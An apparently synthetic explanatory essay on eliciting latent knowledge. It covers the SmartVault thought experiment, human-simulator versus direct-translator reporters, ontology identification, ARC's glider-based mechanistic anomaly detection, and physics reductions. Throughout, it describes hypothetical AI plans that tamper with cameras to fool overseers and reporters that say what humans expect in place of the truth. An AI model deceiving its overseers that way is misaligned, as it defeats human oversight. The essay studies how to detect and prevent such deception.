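# Physics as a test of whether people can translate the concepts of superhuman AI models

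## Eliciting latent knowledge and the problem of unfamiliar concepts

AI researchers use the word "ontology" for the set of objects, properties and relations with which a person or a model represents the world. Most people's ontology includes diamonds, cameras and thieves. A neural network acquires its own ontology during training, which adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions are accurate. Accuracy alone does not require the network to divide up the world as people do. A difference in ontology matters little while people can check the network's output directly. Once a system predicts and plans better than its overseers, they may have to translate concepts that no human has used, or judge claims that rest on them.

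People can practise translating a model's concepts in physics, where a network may learn a correct law of motion but encode it in variables that no physicist would choose, and the people examining it already know the law. Whether success at this would carry over to more capable systems is disputed. The dispute grows out of a problem in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state in its output. ELK is the problem of getting the model to report that information, including facts that its overseers cannot observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the term and the example that most later discussion uses. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of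 alignment.

### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, a building designed to protect a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot work out how to operate them, so an AI system operates them instead. The core of the system is the predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. The system searches over many sequences, scores them using human judgments of the predicted footage, and has the vault execute one whose footage looks good.

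People can follow some of these plans step by step, but many are too intricate, and the owner can judge those only by the camera footage. A wide enough search may find a plan that stops the robber, but also one that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that makes the camera show a diamond whatever is in the room. All three look the same on screen. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, but they do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor. They also think that an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

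Their alternative relies on the predictor already having the missing information. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a robber has tampered with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something. Their informal tests include whether some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and whether the model predicts better because of it. They also consider only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and exclude cases like a thief replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

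To get this information, they add a reporter, a function that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. The obvious way to train it is to have a weak AI operate the vault, clumsily enough that people can see everything that happens, and to reward the reporter for giving the same answers people do. The hope is that it will still answer truthfully about plans that people cannot follow.

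### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The human net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, with whatever occupies that point as its value. Translation is easy to describe in this case. One goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options covers that point.

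A direct translator is a reporter that answers from the part of the predictor's state that represents the fact in question. A human simulator instead takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, then computes what a person would conclude from them, whether or not that conclusion is true.

In symbols, let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $a$ the actions and $v$ the footage, which an accurate predictor forecasts correctly. Let $\tau$ be the correct map from the predictor's nodes to the human's nodes, let $H(a,v)$ be the values a person would give those nodes after seeing $a$ and $v$, and let $g_q$ read off the answer to question $q$. Then

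$$R_{\text{direct}}(q,z) = g_q(\tau(z)), \qquad R_{\text{sim}}(q,z) = g_q(H(a,v)).$$

People who watched the footage provided the training labels, so every label equals $g_q(H(a,v))$ and the human simulator matches all of them. The direct translator matches a label whenever the person was right, that is, whenever $g_q(\tau(z)) = g_q(H(a,v))$. The designers chose only cases that people understand, so the person was always right and both reporters have the same loss.

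| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the top two rows. The reporters' answers differ only in the bottom row, and nobody can supply a trustworthy label for it because the labellers see a diamond. Careless labelling makes the problem worse, since the human simulator reproduces the labellers' errors while training penalizes the direct translator for correct answers.

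### From hidden facts to missing concepts

So far, the owner lacks a fact but has every concept needed to state it. Unfamiliar concepts enter the argument through a series of attempted fixes. Christiano and colleagues treat these as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. A single coherent failure, however unlikely, is enough to defeat a method, so the counterexamples below show what could go wrong but not how often it would.

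The builder's first fix is to change who writes the labels. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the other people watching. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator's plan uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The operator knows what happened and labels the case correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer now loses points. The breaker responds with a stronger imitator, which makes the best inferences possible with human concepts and so checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It passes every test the operator can set and fails only when the vault's AI exploits something that human concepts don't cover. Christiano and colleagues give an example from physics, in which a fact about transistors, based on principles that people do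 not understand, lets an innocent-looking action corrupt the computer's memory.

The next repair is to give people the concepts they lack by having AI assistants help them do science. Christiano and colleagues use "science" for every ordinary way people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Most proposals for keeping such assistants honest break large tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these proposals work. But they see no evident reason why science should acquire the same knowledge as gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, for the same effort. Gradient descent produced the predictor's concepts through many small adjustments that reduced its errors, while science develops concepts through changes that people understand.

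"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares a future version of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well cost far more to train. The paper seeks a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the vault's AI without safeguards, because if safety multiplied that cost, someone would build the cheaper system. Within that budget, the best Bayes net that people can understand may fall short of the predictor's. The problem of the imitator then returns, because it reasons as well as anyone could with the best human science developed within the budget but misses anything that science doesn't cover.

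Much of the argument that follows depends on this step, which is also the least secure. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the efficiency gap is plausible, and they concede that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The protein example relies on intuition about relative efficiency rather than measurement.

The last repair in the series allows for the possibility that gradient descent may be better at science than people are. It is called imitative generalization, and its advocates describe it as speculative. A computer searches over possible changes to the human net and picks the one that would let people, with AI assistance, make the best predictions. People then adopt the changed net as their own picture of the world and use it to label cases. Ideally, the search adds a good theory of transistors and leaves the concepts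 of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

This isn't guaranteed, because the net that predicts best may have no "diamond" or "robber" node. The nodes may also remain but change meaning, which is at least as bad because people might not notice. They would then have an excellent model of the footage but no way to use it to learn about the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues do not think the game ends there, because people who could not discover a model through science might still understand it once they had it. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the simulation's code, enough computing power to run it, and the renderer that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the code's rules themselves. But if they could run the code and see their own lives in the output, they might find within a few years which parts of it correspond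 to tables and people, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. If so, that recognition could provide the signal for training a reporter.

They say that this does not solve the problem. They want to describe *how* people would tell a correct correspondence from an incorrect one, for any model they might receive, and they cannot yet do so. The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, because ordinary ways of steering training can favour the wrong reporter. A penalty on complexity, for example, can favour a human simulator over a direct translator. The simulator has to contain a model of the human, whose size is fixed, while the translator has to contain the map $\tau$, which may grow as the predictor's ontology moves away from ours. If the predictor works in low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room, $\tau$ has to connect fields to atoms,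 molecules, solid bodies and finally people. Once the two ontologies are far enough apart, the human simulator is the simpler reporter, and the penalty selects it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals that other researchers submitted in the two months after the report appeared. Many of them looked for a measurable trait that only a direct translator would have, such as answers that change smoothly when the predictor's state changes slightly. ARC paid a total of $274,000 for proposals that survived every counterexample it had listed up to then, and went on to describe new counterexamples to the main families. Smoothness, for instance, doesn't help if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but completely changes the meaning.

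### Ontology identification before ARC

Ontology identification means finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to which human concepts. Christiano and colleagues use the term for a special case of ELK in which the AI makes inferences in some kind of probabilistic model and the main challenge is to match that model to the human one. They were unsure whether this case made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty. The problem is older than ELK, and it involved physics from the start.

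The earliest write-up they know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), was concerned with agents' goals. Suppose an agent learns classical physics, and its designers tell it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces its classical ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model of the world. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

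He also proposed a way to resolve it. Let $O_0$ be the old ontology and $O_1$ the new one, each a finite set of states. If some map $\phi$ takes states of $O_1$ to states of $O_0$, then a goal $U$ defined on the old states becomes $U \circ \phi$ on the new ones. To choose $\phi$, de Blanc asked that each model be able to stand in for the other. With a second map $\psi$ going from old to new, he sought the pair that makes the following sum as small as possible (his prose describes this quantity, though his printed formula differs slightly):

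$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action $x$, $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and $D$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A good pair of maps lets the agent translate a state into the other ontology, make a prediction there, and translate back with little error.

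De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers that there are five. The best result from ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones, so the goal carried over to the right-hand end, as one would want. He presented the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Christiano and colleagues found a deeper fault, the same one as in the SmartVault example. If someone has tampered with the sensors so that the world looks safe, the map that best reproduces human expectations still sends that state to "safe", because the map is chosen only for agreement about dynamics and sensor readings.

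MIRI's researchers turned the question into a formal research problem. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to score an AI system by the amount of diamond it leaves in the world. One can define diamond by its atomic structure, but the system's world model may be an arbitrary computer program, and someone has to find the atoms in it. That is hard if the program simulates atoms, and harder if it simulates quantum physics. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) gives a reason not to solve this by building today's physics into the system. The world looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries, and a system meant to surpass its programmers' knowledge must be able to discover that their physics is wrong.

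Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because physics defines it precisely, as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The page *ontology identification* considers an agent that can entertain only universes made of classical atoms, and then observes quantum phenomena in experiments. The simplest explanation open to it is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its camera. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe that holds the computer, with unpredictable effects on ours. A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons and continue making diamond, but nobody had a formula that produced this behaviour.

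According to the same page, a system is likely to find a more efficient way to *represent* diamonds long before it finds out anything new about what diamonds are. A change of representation is enough to break the link between a goal and its object, so the danger does not depend on discoveries about fundamental physics. A network that encodes a familiar law in unfamiliar variables presents a similar problem. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis at the University of Tartu, argued that the label "ontology identification" covers many problems, which differ in difficulty and in the methods they need.

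Christiano and colleagues credit MIRI with seeing the problem long before they did. Their version is narrower because it asks only for correct answers to plain questions, whereas MIRI wanted a translation robust enough to judge strange new situations. It is also broader, because it assumes less about the inside of the model, which may contain nothing that anyone would recognise as a picture of the world.

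### What physics would have to test

The story of the aliens' code illustrates the skill at issue. An overseer has a model that predicts well but whose parts are unlabeled. She has to find the parts that correspond to things she cares about, and tell a correct match from one that merely agrees with everything she can check. A physicist faces a similar task when she examines the inside of a network that has learned a pendulum's motion in peculiar variables. Christiano and colleagues use examples of this kind, although they doubt that deep mismatches about physics are what we should expect in practice.

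The physicist can compute the true answer in every case, including those where a right and a wrong translation give different answers. The overseer cannot check the answer in the corresponding cases, where the camera shows a diamond but the diamond may be gone. It is unclear whether recognising a known law in an unfamiliar encoding exercises the skill the overseer would need, or a different skill that requires already knowing the law.

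## The case for practising on systems whose laws are known

In a translation exercise, one team can train a network on a simulated physical system and keep the system's equations secret. A second team, or an automated method, then has to work out what the network's internal variables represent. The first team can mark every answer because it knows the system's true state at every moment. This partly addresses the worry that the exercise trains only a skill that depends on knowing the law beforehand.

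Checking a reporter's answers matters most when a direct translator and a human simulator would answer differently. Nobody can label those cases in the SmartVault, but an experimenter can create them in a simulation. Suppose a camera films a swinging pendulum, and in some runs the string snaps while the camera feed keeps showing an earlier recording. An observer would conclude that the pendulum is still swinging, but the simulation's record of the weight's position shows that it isn't. The experimenter can leave all these runs out of the reporter's training data and then count how often the reporter gets them right.

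Simulated systems also take few resources to run, and an experimenter can make them harder one step at a time. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, for instance, used a mass on a spring. One could add friction, then a second mass, then an unobserved variable, and see at which step a method of translation stops working.

When the method does stop working, the equations help experimenters find out why. The network may never have learned the quantity and may predict by some shortcut instead. It may represent the quantity in a form the method cannot read. Or the method may have picked out something that merely rises and falls with the quantity in the training data. Experimenters can use the equations to design new conditions in which these possibilities lead to different results. This is much harder with a large language model, because nobody has a list of the quantities it ought to contain.

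Christiano and colleagues give another reason to work on simple cases early. A safety method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after those systems reach human level, with little warning and little time to replace it. Simplified examples let researchers find such failures sooner. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor will be a messy collection of heuristics rather than a simple Bayes net. But they would find it strange if a reporter that works on the messy predictor had to fail on the simple one, and they expect messiness to make honest reporting harder, if anything. If they are right, a method that fails in physics is probably a bad method, but one that succeeds there still needs to be tested on harder cases.

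### Why the aliens' code is not yet a method

The story in which aliens hand over the code of our universe is an extreme version of the same exercise. The people in it can run the code and watch the result, so someone who guesses that certain variables encode a table can test the guess on thousands of other scenes. A wrong guess should soon produce nonsense, such as tables that disappear when the camera turns away, while the right one would make sense of many scenes at once. This helps explain why Christiano and colleagues think understanding might "click into place".

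Training a reporter on that signal, however, still requires a description of how people would recognise a correct correspondence. Christiano and colleagues do not expect anyone to have time to carry out the procedure they have in mind, but they would be satisfied with good reason to believe that a team of people and AI assistants *could* do so, given long enough. Without that description, a search for a reporter that fits the labels may still produce a human simulator. Its answers might even seem right to people, because they always agree with what people would have concluded.

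### Finding a glider

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for a criterion that a machine could apply. The idea is to identify a concept by what it explains. One first notices a regularity in the observations, then finds whatever in the model is responsible for it. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from late 2022, works through an example.

The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further to the right and one further down. ARC chose the game, which also appears in an appendix to the ELK report, because it is much simpler than real physics. ARC says the same reasoning would apply just as well to finding "strawberry" in a model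 of quantum field theory.

Suppose some scientists cannot see the grid and do not know the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists observe this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they don't know what it is made of. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm the guess, because a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, or 25 cells in 100 steps.

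The scientists train a model to generate sensor readings like the ones they have recorded, and the model reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns. Suppose it fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reads off the two sensor cells. Gliders then occur inside the model, but nothing in it is labelled as a glider.

To find them, ARC looks for a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity without proving that the estimate is right. ARC starts by assuming that things are independent and drops that assumption only where there is a reason to. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$. If the primality of $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime with probability about $1/(\ln n)^2$. The sum of this over all $n$ is infinite, which suggests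 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians generally find this kind of argument convincing.

The crudest heuristic argument about the grid treats every cell as independent of every other. If each is alive with probability $p$, the rules make a given cell alive one step later with probability

$$p' = 84\,p^3(1-p)^6 + 56\,p^4(1-p)^5.$$

Starting from 10%, this gives about 5% after one step. ARC puts the next value at about 0.75%, and after that the estimate falls towards zero extremely fast. Only the first step is exact, because neighbouring cells are strongly correlated from then on, and stable clumps of live cells, known as ash, can last indefinitely. ARC isn't worried by those errors here, but if all cells are independent, A and B are independent too, which leaves the hundredfold surplus unexplained.

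A better argument also considers gliders that pass through both A and B. A glider appears in the starting grid with probability about 0.004% per cell. (This matches $4 \times 0.1^5$, since a glider heading in a given direction cycles through four shapes of five cells each.) According to the crude argument, the rest of the grid soon empties, so the glider probably meets nothing on its way. If it lies on the right diagonal, it passes through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This raises the estimated rate of A-B patterns to about 0.004% per step, forty times the rate expected by chance and within a factor of three of the observed rate. ARC still considers this estimate poor and easy to improve. Leaving out gliders that form after the start makes it too low, and underestimating the ash that gliders run into makes it too high.

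### From an explanation to a detector

The scientists could read this argument and work out that a glider is a certain pattern of five cells. The Alignment Research Center wants a program to apply the argument instead, because it is unclear whether anyone could "understand" the equivalent argument about a network with trillions of parameters. The argument involves two events inside the model: the five cells of a glider appear ($X$), and nothing gets in the way ($Y$). When a new A-B pattern occurs, the program checks whether $X$ and $Y$ both happened in that run. If they did, it attributes the pattern to a glider. Otherwise, it attributes the pattern to coincidence or some other mechanism.

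This check is easy for an argument with two steps. ARC is tentatively optimistic that a similar check is possible for heuristic arguments in general. It is more confident about cumulant propagation, a method that carries averages, correlations and higher-order statistics through a computation one stage at a time.

If the check works, the program has located the concept "glider" without anybody having to understand it. People who know the rules of the game can then test the program on odd cases, and ARC found several it might get wrong.

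A realistic argument would list several ways for an A-B pattern to arise. In ARC's illustration, gliders produce one on 0.004% of steps, coincidence on 0.0001% and "acorns" on 0.000001%. An acorn is a small pattern that grows into a large, disorderly spread of cells. ARC isn't sure that an acorn could set off both sensors at the right interval, but uses it as a stand-in for rare mechanisms. A detector that accepts every listed mechanism would wrongly accept acorns as gliders. The scientists can rule out coincidences by asking for an explanation of the *correlation* between A and B, because coincidences contribute nothing to it. This probably won't exclude every other mechanism. If the sensors are built out of cells, for example, somebody could build a machine in the grid to convince the scientists that a glider has passed, and such machines would account for a vanishingly small part of the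 correlation.

ARC therefore sets a threshold. Suppose that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation in the training data and acorns for the other 0.01%, and that the scientists demand an argument that accounts for at least 99.9%. They then treat a new case $x$ as suspect on the following condition:

$$\text{flag } x \iff \text{some argument } \pi \text{ accounts for at least } 99.9\% \text{ of the correlation but does not cover } x.$$

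An argument that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.99%, so the detector flags every acorn. ARC had earlier hoped that the simplest adequate argument would leave out the acorns, but came to think this would not always work.

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases in which a familiar result comes about by an unfamiliar mechanism. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the diamond in the vault. The cameras normally show a diamond because one is there. If a plan would produce the same footage by corrupting the camera, an argument that explains the normal footage need not explain this footage. If it doesn't, the detector flags the plan, and the owner needs no concept of how the corruption works. That would be a large gain, because the attempts to label tampering correctly all failed once the vault's AI exploited something that human concepts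 don't cover.

### Gliders with an unusual history

Glider guns, larger patterns that emit one glider after another, show the drawback of this gain. Each of these gliders causes an A-B pattern in the ordinary way. But the argument is about gliders that form by chance in the starting grid, so it may not cover gliders from a gun, and the detector flags them. The scientists wanted to know whether a glider had passed, but they learn only that something unusual happened.

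They could fix this by adding examples of guns to the training data, if they had examples with trustworthy labels. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supposes that they might not, because guns may appear only in worlds that contain complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the labellers. ARC regards this as a potentially serious problem, because an anomaly detector might be useful but would not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

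ARC proposes to fix this by using the two sensors to triangulate. The firings of A and B have many common causes, including the glider's formation, the gun that emitted it and whatever produced the gun. The glider in flight is the latest of these. To single it out, ARC would consider only arguments that account for the correlation in the training data and also for A firing and for B firing in the new case. If any such argument fails to account for the A-B correlation in the new case, the detector flags the case.

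Suppose a glider comes from a gun. An argument that explains B's firing must show that the glider passed through A and met no debris. To explain the training data as well, it must show that any glider that passes through A and meets no debris reaches B 100 steps later. An argument that shows both also explains the new A-B pattern, wherever the glider came from. If A and B instead fired for unrelated reasons, some argument will explain each firing without connecting the two, and the detector will correctly flag the case.

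It is not obvious what a correlation in a single case even means. ARC thinks that cumulant propagation can make sense of it, does not know how far this extends to other kinds of heuristic argument, and leaves open whether the repair works. The verdicts it hopes for are these:

| What happens | Does it count as a glider? |
|---|---|
| One glider passes through A and a different one passes through B | No |
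| A glider passes through A and hits debris, and a new glider immediately forms nearby and heads for B | No |
| A glider hits debris and starts to fall apart, then hits more debris that restores it | Probably not, unless such recoveries are common in the training data |
| A gun emits the glider | Yes, if the repair works |
| Special machinery clears debris out of the glider's path | Yes, if the repair works, though it also depends on how the scientists specify gliders |

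The detector could also flag every new run, which would make it useless. One can split an argument about gliders into a part for runs in which some event $E$ happens, such as certain cells being alive at the start, and a part for runs in which it does not. Every new run has *some* feature that was rare in training. If one chooses that feature as $E$ and keeps only the part for runs without it, that part still accounts for nearly all of the correlation in the training data but does not cover the new run, so the detector flags the run.

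A preference for simple arguments might prevent this, but ARC hoped to rule it out through the arguments' structure. If the reasoning never uses the assumption that $E$ is absent, perhaps it should count as covering runs in which $E$ is present. Alternatively, one could fix a single argument at the start and only let people remove parts of it, so they cannot bring in an irrelevant $E$. ARC thought either approach could plausibly work.

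When ARC applies the method to strawberries, it identifies a strawberry as the normal cause of a set of observations that tend to occur together, such as the shape, red colour, seeds and flavour. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field counts, though this depends on the same speculative repair. A convincing laboratory imitation does not count, and neither does an atom-for-atom replica, whose properties occur together because a machine copied them and not for the usual reason. ARC at first took the replica's exclusion for a bug but later decided it was correct. Someone who asks an AI to move them across town does not want it to kill them and assemble a perfect copy at the destination. Knowing a system's rules therefore settles what happened in every case, but not which cases people want a concept to include.

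### The cost of finding an explanation

All of this assumes that somebody has found the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into formalising what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether those explanations cover a given case. It treats finding the explanations as the main technical risk.

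An explanation can be larger than the model it explains, which complicates the hope that training could search for both at once. The rules of the game of life, for example, fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation of some correlation might involve a pattern of 250 cells. But gliders produce a noticeable correlation only because the grid is large enough for them to form often by chance. A search that examines random cells, using as much computation as the model spends on simulating them, will find gliders about as fast as the simulation produces them. ARC conjectured on this basis that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model, but it had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample.

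ARC does not require people to understand the explanations, and it considers its goal easier than that of most attempts to interpret networks. If even this goal proved too hard, the deeper problem might be that no one can efficiently learn to tell good actions from sensor tampering, even with perfect labels for every case. In that case, it would no longer be accurate to say that the model has knowledge it does not report.

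### ARC's agenda in 2025 and 2026

Matolcsi (2025) worked on the plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and gave a sceptical account of it in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and anyone explaining the model has to take that as given. But they then need a principled reason not to also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever people test it.

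He used an example from physics to illustrate a related difficulty. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation of the model's behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A search for good explanations might use up its available compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never had, before it reached anything relevant to deception. People who examine a physics network face a similar risk, because they already know the law and may read it into a network that has learned only some of its consequences.

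Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, commented on Matolcsi's post that ARC's position had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system without taking any facts as given. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess program and a given opponent how much less likely the program is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games and counting the wins. Only facts about an unknown source of data, such as human text, need to be taken as given. Christiano also no longer thinks that anyone has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation, because he hopes for a single explanation of roughly the same size as the network. Someone still has to choose which facts about the outside world to include.

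He considers that remaining problem manageable. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably do so earlier, when trying to explain networks in well-defined computational environments. A simulated physical system is such an environment, so by his reasoning it is a sensible place to look for an early failure.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, someone might simulate billiard balls, expect them to spread evenly over the table and find that they favour one side. Christiano argues that people have eventually understood why in essentially every case like this, and he thinks it very likely that neural networks are no different in principle. The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's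 chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. ARC has recently spent little time using explanations to identify the causes of regularities, as in the glider example, because he thinks the bottleneck is finding explanations at all.

Most of the current work addresses an easier question than identifying concepts. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), researcher Mike Winer's personal view, centres on the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that, for any network architecture, there is a mechanistic method that, averaged over random networks of that architecture, estimates a network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs. Roughly, a method is mechanistic if it never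 assumes that a network's unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour already examined.

Winer's example is the question of whether numbers below $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of them and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and suppose that one has computed $\lambda$ for a set $M$ of $m$ numbers. The two ways of estimating the average are

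$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M}\lambda(i), \qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i \in M}\lambda(i).$$

Sampling extends the result for $M$ to all the other numbers. The mechanistic estimate assumes that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and that each number's value is independent of the others, so checking a number changes only that number's contribution. The estimate can be badly wrong if this assumption is false. ARC claims that there would then be a further heuristic argument that corrects the estimate, as the glider argument corrected the one for the two sensors.

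The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a mechanistic method that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, when the weights are random. It has also opened a public contest to improve on its methods for such networks. Trained networks, however, have learned structure, and Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify this structure and use it in an estimate. He also writes that nobody has stated mechanistic anomaly detection as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner".

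Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a version without explanations. They trained detectors to use a model's internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from those in training. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers judged that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. Because these detectors flag unusual internal features, not failures of an explanation, the result is weak evidence about whether ARC's own proposal would work.

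Winer also notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can extract more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could conceal its workings to that degree, examining the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. The people in the story of the aliens' code have only the finished code. An experimenter who trains a small network on a known physical system can save the network at every step and test whether that record makes translation easier.

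## Whether a correct translation can be derived and is unique

Physicists often connect two descriptions of the world by deriving one from the other. General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while Newton's theory treats it as a force. But if we assume weak gravity and low speeds, we can derive a close approximation of Newton's equations from Einstein's. The derivation also shows which quantities in the two theories correspond to each other. Philosophers call this kind of derivation an intertheoretic reduction.

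A brute-force approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to write down human physics as a formal model, then prove that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions. The proof would supply a correspondence between the two ontologies, which a reporter could use to answer questions. The reporter would not be trained to match human answers, so training could not turn it into a human simulator. The approach assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the network only predicts and does not try to mislead anyone, so that it can be treated as a theory of physics.

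The proof's scope depends on what "normal conditions" means. If it means low speeds and weak gravity, a thief using a screwdriver is still operating under normal conditions. A physical model detailed enough to include the camera's electronics would cover most ways of tampering with the camera, and the owner could define a diamond by its carbon lattice and look for one. But if it means that nobody has interfered with the vault, the proof covers only cases the owner can already judge. Either way, the proof leaves out plans that exploit physics people don't know, such as the transistor effect that Christiano and colleagues imagined.

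The predictor's structure may also make this approach difficult. It may mix levels, with variables for atoms in one part of the vault and a single variable for "robber" in another. It may use several models of physics at once, perhaps one for smoke and another for doors. Or it may rely on heuristics instead of laws, such as learning that unsupported objects fall without learning anything like a theory of gravity. The predictor's knowledge would then arguably include only what follows from its heuristics, not what follows from the law, so a reporter would have less to report. A sufficiently flexible kind of reduction might handle all three problems, but someone would have to develop it first.

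Philosophers of physics have studied reduction since the 1940s, and their work gives little support to one argument for the approach, that the correspondence between human physics and the true physics must be unique. The reasoning is that human physics is evidently about something in particular, which it would not be if several matches were equally good, so there should be one canonical match.

### What a reduction has to show

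In Ernest Nagel's classic account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's laws, together with auxiliary assumptions and "bridge laws" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intertheory Relations in Physics*). A bridge law connects a term that appears only in the reduced theory to terms of the reducing theory. For example, a bridge law has to connect "temperature" to something about the motion of molecules.

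The textbook derivation of Newtonian gravity from general relativity shows what a bridge law does. For a weak field that does not change over time, one writes the component of the spacetime metric that governs time as

$$g_{00} \approx -\left(1 + \frac{2\Phi}{c^2}\right).$$

Einstein's theory then gives, for slow bodies in free fall and for matter of density $\rho$,

$$\frac{d^2\mathbf{x}}{dt^2} \approx -\nabla\Phi, \qquad \nabla^2\Phi \approx 4\pi G\rho.$$

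These are Newton's equations, with $\Phi$ as the gravitational potential. The formula for $g_{00}$ is the bridge law. It identifies Newton's potential with a slight slowing of clocks, about seven parts in ten billion at the Earth's surface.

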